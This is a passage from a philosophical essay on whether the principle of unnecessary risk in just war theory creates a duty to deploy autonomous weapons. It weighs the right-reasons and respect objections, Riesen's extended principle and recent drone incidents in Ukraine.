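Even if machines can never exercise moral judgment, they might still kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers do. The authors distinguish three kinds of mistake that lead soldiers to break the rules of war. A soldier who takes a camera for a gun makes an empirical mistake, because she has the facts wrong. She makes a moral mistake if she knows the facts but gives too little weight to the lives of the people next door. She makes a practical mistake if she decides correctly but shoots too late or hits the wrong person because she is exhausted.

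Autonomous weapons might make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do, since they can process more information, react faster and never get tired. The authors accept this, and Danaher illustrates it with invented figures. A human soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because she is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5 per cent of the time. In a hundred attacks, the machine would pick fifteen fewer wrong targets. The people spared would seem to have little reason to care that the machine lacked moral judgment.

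The anti-codifiability thesis cannot settle this comparison. McDowell held that any code will fail in some cases, which is true whether it fails once in ten attacks or once in a million.

Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, a chapter in a book that Strawser and Jenkins helped to edit, argues that an autonomous weapon doesn't have to replace soldiers everywhere. A conscientious commander can limit its use to situations where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible. The programmer then only has to find some situations in which killing is clearly permissible, not define in general when it is. Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars, seems to suit this approach better than a machine that patrols a town, although people may be standing next to a radar.

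In *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, Arandjelović says Burri concedes too much. He thinks moral judgment resists codification only because people are inconsistent, with themselves and with one another, so critics demand more of machines than of humans. This is unfair to McDowell, whose claim was about people who judge well. If a wise and perfectly consistent person also found that every code gave the wrong answer in some cases, inconsistency could not be the explanation.

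### Acting for the right reasons

The authors' other objection, the right-reasons objection, is that a machine cannot act for moral reasons even when it does exactly what morality requires.

Just war theory traditionally requires a state to go to war with the right intention as well as a just cause. A government that fights off an invader only because it wants to seize the invader's oil fields has a just cause but lacks the right intention. Augustine and Aquinas also cared about the intentions of individual soldiers, and the authors follow them in holding that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions in war must make them for the right reasons.

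They then argue that a machine does not act for reasons at all, because they think that acting for a reason requires a mental attitude and that an artificial intelligence has none. Many philosophers think that acting for a reason means acting on a belief and a desire. A soldier, for example, fires because she wants to protect a town and believes that the battery is shelling it. Others think that she must regard some fact as counting in favour of firing, which is also a mental attitude.

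They support the requirement with two imaginary soldiers who fight in a just war and obey the rules of discrimination and proportionality. The racist soldier kills because he hates the enemy's race. The sociopathic soldier hates nobody and takes no pleasure in killing, but he doesn't regard the harm he causes as a reason against causing it. In the description of the case, which Dombrovszki quotes in full, he joins up "perhaps due to a love of following orders" and fights well precisely because the suffering does not affect him. They expect most people to object to sending either man to war. If the objection to the sociopath is that he cannot act for moral reasons, it applies equally to an autonomous weapon.

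Real armies recruit some sociopaths by accident. The authors regret this, but they think a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to war would be much worse, and that a state would in effect adopt such a policy by buying autonomous weapons.

People may also dislike these soldiers because they don't trust them. A man who kills out of hatred is likely to break the rules when nobody is looking. Burri, as Arandjelović reports, notes that the sociopath behaves well only because his superiors give him decent orders, whereas the right-reasons objection concerns a machine that always chooses correctly. The authors stipulate that both men keep to the rules, but readers may find this hard to believe of such men.

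*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) criticises the requirement itself for confusing what makes a person good with what makes an act good. Mill had made a similar distinction. Someone who rescues a drowning child in the hope of a reward does the right thing, even if he deserves little praise. The 2015 authors disagree and borrow an example in which a man who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, but if he does it to make her boyfriend jealous, he acts spitefully. His intention does change what kind of act it is, but whether an act is generous is a different question from whether it is permissible, and the racist soldier case is about permissibility. If he is the only person who can stop the battery from firing on the town, he surely ought to stop it, and the townspeople would not want him to wait until his motives improved.

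Purves, Jenkins and the military ethicist Michael Skerker later conceded a further weakness in the objection. It "cuts both ways" because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. Arandjelović thinks professional soldiers seldom kill for the right reasons, because they have handed the decision to fight to their governments.

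Skerker and colleagues therefore replaced the requirement with a different one. They argue that soldiers on both sides implicitly give up their right not to be attacked, but only with respect to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. A human soldier has this capacity even when she kills from a bad motive, but a machine lacks it, so an officer who sends a machine wrongs the soldiers it kills. This argument avoids the problem of evil motives, but it relies on the moral equality of combatants. Strawser, who did not write this paper, had rejected that doctrine in 2010, following McMahan, so he cannot easily use the new argument to repair the old one.

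Madock (2024) makes a less successful criticism in *Robot warfare*. He imagines two countries that agree to settle a dispute by sending only machines to fight in an area without people. He thinks this war must be permissible because nobody gets hurt, yet the right-reasons objection would forbid it because the machines have no reasons for what they do. But the objection is to machines making life-and-death decisions, and a machine that destroys another machine makes no such decision. The objection is also meant to provide only a pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons, so it need not forbid this war.

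### Landmines and driverless cars

Strawser and his co-authors tested the right-reasons objection on a hypothetical landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. The improved mine chooses whom to kill, but not for the right reasons, so they accept that it faces a serious moral objection that the ordinary mine does not. They add that its better discrimination must also count in its favor.

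This result is awkward. Suppose an army replaces every mine in a field with one whose sensor never mistakes a civilian for a soldier. The new mines kill only soldiers whom the old mines would also have killed, and civilians can now cross safely. No soldier who dies in the field has a worse complaint than before. Yet on the authors' view, the sensor adds a moral objection to the mine, even though it only prevents explosions. Most people would probably conclude that the objection is very weak, or that the mine does not "choose" in any sense that matters.

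Driverless cars are another hard case for the authors' argument. A car whose brakes fail may have to choose between swerving towards one pedestrian and carrying on towards another, and it can't act for moral reasons any more than an autonomous weapon can. They answer that people build cars for peaceful purposes, and that a car only rarely makes lethal decisions, while an autonomous weapon makes them all the time.

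Dombrovszki finds neither answer convincing. He argues that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so a fair comparison should count only the civilians each machine kills by accident, and that the difference in those deaths is slight. This misses the objection, which concerns the reasons behind every killing, including lawful ones. His complaint that the paper never specifies how many lethal decisions are too many is stronger. All the driverless cars in a country might well face more such decisions in a year than a few dozen autonomous weapons would in a short war.

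On the machines' purpose, Dombrovszki replies that just war theory allows a state to use weapons in its defence, and that an army may deploy autonomous ones to protect civilians and end a war sooner. The appeal to purpose also creates a difficulty for the authors' own argument. The peaceful aims of a car's makers do not give the car a moral reason for swerving. If those aims nevertheless make the car's decision acceptable, the aims of a commander defending a town might do the same for her weapon's decision.

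The authors were prepared to concede this point. They wrote that society should set a high standard before letting any artificial intelligence make morally serious decisions, and that perhaps no autonomous system could meet it. Their position is consistent, but it requires them to accept a conclusion about cars that they had hoped to avoid.

### The weapon as an instrument

Riesen thinks comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers is a mistake. On the Blog of the APA, he argues that the weapons are not moral agents and do not need human-like judgment, because they carry out judgments that people have already made. For example, people decide in advance what counts as a surrender, or how much unintended harm is acceptable in a given setting. Engineers have to test whether a machine can apply those decisions reliably, and philosophers cannot settle that question by reasoning alone.

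If Riesen is right, the sociopathic soldier is a poor comparison because an autonomous weapon is like a rifle, and the reasons that matter are those of the people who build it and send it into battle. Dombrovszki reaches a similar view by arguing that commanders are responsible for what their soldiers do, so it may be enough for the commanders to have the right intention. The 2015 article had rejected a version of this idea by comparing soldiers with police officers, whose motives matter even when they are carrying out official duties. That comparison may not extend to weapons, since police officers have motives and Riesen denies that a weapon needs any.

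Skerker and colleagues discuss a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Robillard, who holds that an autonomous weapon merely follows conditional orders written by its designers. They reply that soldiers have no moral relationship with weapon designers, since otherwise an enemy could lawfully kill a retired engineer for an aircraft she worked on thirty years ago. This reply is less effective against Riesen, who can say that the officer who launches the weapon makes the decision. Skerker and colleagues grant that a simple machine is only a means by which a person kills, but they deny that this is true of a highly sophisticated one, which picks its own targets.

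Riesen's reply is most convincing where people can foresee what the weapon will meet. Judgments made in advance are a kind of code, so McDowell's point applies to them too, and sooner or later a case will come up that nobody thought of. A weapon hunting warships in the open ocean may meet very few such cases. A weapon used in a town might meet a fighter carrying a wounded child, or a man who waves a white shirt while his friends keep shooting. If the commander had not considered these cases, there would be no judgment for the weapon to carry out.

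## Whether the duty extends to autonomous weapons

Strawser and his co-authors made two concessions in the notes of their 2015 article. After quoting the principle of unnecessary risk, they wrote that a parallel argument clearly exists for a duty to deploy fully autonomous weapons. They called such arguments "compelling" but did not pursue them. In a later note, they said they did not want an absolute prohibition. They saw a strong pro tanto reason against letting machines make life-or-death decisions, but thought it could be outweighed if the machines behaved significantly better than human soldiers, for example by making fewer moral or practical mistakes.

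This is compatible with Strawser's 2010 verdict that the objections override the principle, since a reason that prevails now can be outweighed later. But the 2010 verdict covered a whole class of weapons, while in the 2015 note the verdict depends on how well a particular machine performs. If a machine did far better than soldiers, the reason against using it would still count but would be outweighed, leaving little to block the argument for a duty. Anyone who still wanted a ban would need other grounds, such as the worry, which the authors also mention, that these weapons are harder to control than soldiers.

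Strawser's principle excludes any means that violates the demands of justice. If having a machine kill someone were unjust in that sense, the principle would give a commander no reason to send one, however many soldiers it protected. Strawser instead treats the objection to autonomous weapons as one that could override or outweigh the duty, so he needs some idea of how much weight it has.

### How much the right-reasons objection must weigh

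In Danaher's example, the soldier picks 20 wrong targets in 100 attacks and the machine 5. Suppose each attack kills one person, and count the killing of a wrong person as 1. Let *r* be the extra badness of a killing by something that cannot act for moral reasons. The right-reasons objection applies to every killing, lawful or not, so the totals for 100 attacks are:

- soldier: 20
- machine: 5 + 100*r*

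The soldier is preferable only if *r* is greater than 0.15. Anyone who favours the soldier must therefore think that about seven killings without moral reasons add as much wrong as one killing of the wrong person.

This assumes that the soldier always acts for the right reasons. If soldiers only sometimes do, and killing from a bad motive is no better than killing from no motive, the objection counts against them too. The required weight is then 0.15 divided by the share of their killings done for the right reasons.

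| Machine's wrong targets per 100 attacks | Fewer than the soldier's 20 by | *r* must exceed, if soldiers always act for the right reasons | *r* must exceed, if they do so half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The last row is a problem for the 2015 paper. If soldiers always act for the right reasons and *r* is more than 0.20, even a flawless machine could not outweigh the objection in this example, so the paper's concession would have no effect. Compared with a soldier who errs only twice in 100 attacks, a flawless machine would be preferable only if *r* were below 0.02. The paper requires the machine to be "significantly" better but gives no figure, and neither does Strawser's condition about capability.

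Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, rejects this kind of comparison, arguing that the standard for sparing civilians is perfection. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters is not excused because other soldiers kill three. That is true of deliberate and negligent killing, but Danaher's soldier errs because he is slow and misreads the scene. A commander who sends him can foresee those errors just as she can foresee the machine's. If a foreseeable error rate rules out the machine, it seems to rule out the soldier too, a conclusion only pacifists would welcome.

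### What autonomy adds to a drone crew's safety

Danaher compares a machine with a soldier, but where Strawser's duty holds, a remotely piloted drone has already replaced the soldier. On the Blog of the APA, Riesen asks on Strawser's behalf whether anyone can be safer than an operator in a bunker in Nevada. The principle of unnecessary risk counts only lethal risk, and moving from a remotely piloted drone to an autonomous one removes almost none. If the two are equally accurate, even a weak objection to autonomous weapons is enough reason to keep the human operator.

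The argument for autonomy is much stronger where remote control fails. Sparrow explains that long-range drones send huge amounts of data through satellites, which an enemy can jam or destroy. Submarines have to keep radio silence near the enemy, so nobody can steer an uncrewed one in combat. Air combat may also become too fast for humans to react.

Suppose the enemy jams the drone in the earlier hypothetical case of the rocket battery. The commander must choose between a jet, with a 2 per cent chance of losing the pilot, and an aircraft that finds the battery by itself. If the autonomous aircraft is as accurate as the jet, it saves two pilots in 100 missions, as the drone did, so Strawser's principle supports it just as strongly. If each mission kills one person and a pilot's death counts as 1, *r* must exceed 0.02 to justify sending the pilot.

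Some weapons already in use need no link to an operator for part of an attack. Both sides in Ukraine have drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, describes AI as common in the final stage of strikes that people have planned. If a person has already chosen the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in Strawser's sense, although it avoids much of the jamming problem. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* reports a 2025 case with a little more autonomy, in which three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike themselves.

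A few reports describe weapons that selected their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of one test two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. A weapon with those instructions does not discriminate between soldiers and civilians, so using it could be permissible only in an area without civilians.

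Kramer (2026) reported the other case, from July 2026, in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Russian operators directed a drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, adds that the onboard software picked out propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed them, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, so there was no link to jam. In the 2015 article's terms, missing the tanks was a practical mistake, of a kind a human pilot could also make.

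Autonomous weapons exist, but these reports contain no figure comparable to Danaher's 5 per cent. To show that a duty applies, someone would have to compare a weapon's errors with those of drone crews or pilots in similar conditions, and two or three incidents are too few for that comparison.

### Riesen's extended principle

Riesen, whose argument doesn't depend on jamming, thinks Strawser "unfairly stacks the deck" by counting only lethal risk. His extended principle of unnecessary risk holds that a state should avoid exposing its soldiers to unnecessary "moral, psychological, and lethal risk". A drone operator in Nevada faces psychological risks, including depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt, as well as moral risk, which is the risk of becoming blameworthy.

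Riesen argues that if an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war as reliably as the average drone crew, the state ought to use it, because fewer people will then have to make lethal decisions. He addresses the argument to people who already accept Strawser's case for drones, and he leaves open whether other objections might outweigh it. He concludes that states should keep developing these weapons and not ban them yet.

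To show that moral risk matters, Riesen imagines a house that holds three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to strike it, or a panel of eleven officers, ethicists and civilians votes. Even if both are equally likely to choose correctly, Riesen prefers the panel because its members would share the blame for a mistake. He compares blame with pain, saying that 100 units of pain for one person are worse than 1 unit each for 100 people. If the badness of pain grew with its square, the one person's pain would count as 10,000 and the hundred people's as 100. He expects blame for an autonomous weapon's mistakes to spread in the same way among designers, testers, regulators and senior officers.

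Blame probably does not divide like this. Someone who votes with ten others for a wrongful killing may be as blameworthy as someone who orders it alone. Otherwise a murderer could reduce his guilt by recruiting accomplices. Riesen also says that spreading responsibility might make a drone pilot careless but cannot affect a machine. Spreading responsibility could still affect the people who set the machine's limits and decide when to launch it.

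A reader of the post pointed out that people who worked on the atomic bomb later suffered from guilt, so autonomous weapons might only shift that burden to others. Riesen replied that moving it from 18-year-olds to commanders, contractors and international bodies would be an improvement. This is a good point about fairness, even if the total blame stays the same.

The psychological part of his argument is stronger, and Strawser had already written about a similar problem. In 2014 he and Michael Robillard argued that a society can morally exploit its soldiers by leaving the hard choices of war to people not equipped to make them. The 2015 article grants that a machine would not suffer from such choices, but denies that this alone is a reason to prefer machines. Society should instead take more care to recruit only people reasonably capable of making these decisions.

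This answer to Riesen is incomplete. When pilots are in danger of being shot down, Strawser says that a pilot should not be in the aircraft if her presence adds nothing, rather than telling the air force to recruit more capable pilots. Riesen can similarly argue that an operator should not be exposed to trauma if her involvement adds nothing, since even a well-chosen operator may suffer it.

Strawser's best reply is that the burden on the operator's conscience can serve the goal. According to Skerker and colleagues, someone fit to make these decisions has the capacity to suffer over taking a life. If this capacity leads an operator to hold her fire when she should, then the risk of distress serves the goal, as does the medic's risk in running across open ground. But this reply works only if her conscience affects what she does, and Riesen's conclusion covers only machines that follow the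 rules as well as she does. If the results are equal, the harm to her has to be weighed against *r* alone, and the disagreement returns to the right-reasons objection.

Riesen also argues that these weapons could reduce harm to the enemy and civilians. Since no one dies when an army loses a machine, commanders can make it wait until it is more certain of its target, or use non-lethal force. He cites John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that would attack weapons instead of the people holding them. But Riesen grants that the argument applies to remotely piloted machines too, so it isn't a reason to remove the operator.

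### A fair distribution of risk

The last two chapters of *Killing by Remote Control* would make the duty easier to extend to autonomous weapons. Stephen Kershnar titled his chapter "Autonomous Weapons Pose No Moral Problem". If he is right, *r* is zero, and a commander would have to send an autonomous weapon whenever it spared her soldiers a deadly risk and was no worse in other respects. George Lucas, whom Riesen quotes, wrote that morality and legality are the responsibility "of the system as a whole", which includes people as well as machines. This fits Riesen's view of the weapon as an instrument. The duty would then depend on whether engineers had built a reliable weapon and officers had used it as intended.

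Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that a lower death toll is not enough to justify these weapons, because it also matters who bears the risk. An army that sends robots removes the danger to its own soldiers but leaves civilians on the other side exposed to the robots' mistakes.

They use an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman to explain when this is fair. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. Those people can reasonably object. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves 10 expected deaths. Everyone is safer than before, although some people benefit more than others.

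Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons are acceptable only if they expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and only if that risk is as low as is technologically feasible. For example, they thought that autonomous weapons patrolling Ukraine's eastern border would probably qualify if they attacked only Russian armour and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

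If a weapon met these conditions, some of the civilian deaths it caused might be nobody's fault, just as nobody is at fault when a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge. Riesen cites Simpson and Müller when he says that blame will move up the chain of command, but on their account nobody would be to blame for some of the deaths.

Simpson and Müller offer their conditions as necessary for the use of autonomous weapons to be permissible, and do not claim that meeting them creates a duty to use the weapons. Adding these conditions to Strawser's principle would make it stricter, because he requires only that a new weapon be no worse for civilians. But Simpson and Müller compare the weapon with an all-human army, so a state that already flies drones could replace them with autonomous weapons that kill more civilians than the drones did, as long as they killed fewer than infantry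 would. They could rule this out only through their feasibility requirement, whereas Strawser rules it out directly by comparing each weapon with the one it replaces.

### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might identify targets reliably in some settings, such as at sea, in the air or against tanks, and perhaps more reliably than people. He still wants a treaty to ban them, because he thinks using them fails to respect the people they kill. He starts from Thomas Nagel's argument in "War and Massacre" (1972) that whatever a soldier intentionally does to an enemy must be aimed at him as a person. If a machine selects the target, Sparrow writes, there is in some sense "no one who decides" whether that person should die.

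Sparrow acknowledges a weakness in this argument. If the machine is only a tool, the officer who launches it is in much the same position as one who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates without knowing who is there. He therefore appeals to convention, arguing that customs partly determine what counts as mutilating a corpse, but mutilation is still wrong even though the dead person feels nothing. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots killing people, and concludes that sending a robot to kill the enemy treats them "like vermin".

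If Sparrow is right, killing by robot violates the demands of justice, and Strawser's principle cannot create a duty to do it. But conventions change, and Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to military robots, much as they got used to self-checkout tills. The comparison is a bit flippant, but it shows a real difficulty, because Sparrow's objection would weaken as the public lost its aversion. Governments have not settled the matter either. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons over two years, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

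Jenkins and Purves replied to Sparrow in a 2016 paper also titled *Robots and Respect*. They argued that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. If an army may send soldiers, they said, and machines would probably kill fewer civilians, then sending the machines is consistent with respect. Sparrow answered that an army owes respect to more people than the civilians it spares. He is right, but that doesn't show that using the machine disrespects the soldiers it attacks. Skerker and colleagues point out that weapons such as poison gas and napalm are evil in themselves because they cause gratuitous suffering, which autonomous weapons need not do.

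Skerker, Purves and Jenkins gave Sparrow's complaint a new basis. They argue that soldiers accept attack only from opponents who understand the value of a life, and that those opponents cannot pass the permission on. Similarly, a client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not agreed to let him send them to another firm. On their view, an autonomous weapon has no legitimate targets, even if it never mistakes a civilian for a soldier.

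This would be the most damaging objection to an extended duty. On this view, the weapon violates the rights of the people it is meant to kill, so by Strawser's principle the safety of one's own soldiers could not justify using it. Skerker and colleagues do not claim that much, however, and take no position on whether their objection outweighs the good such weapons might do.

Strawser, who rejects the moral equality of combatants, can also deny that soldiers hand this right over to particular opponents. On McMahan's view, a soldier who fights for an unjust cause loses the right because of what he is doing, so it is hard to see why it would matter whether a person or a machine attacks him. If Strawser keeps this view, he needs some other reason to exclude autonomous weapons. He and his co-authors offered one in 2015, but they never specified how much weight it has.
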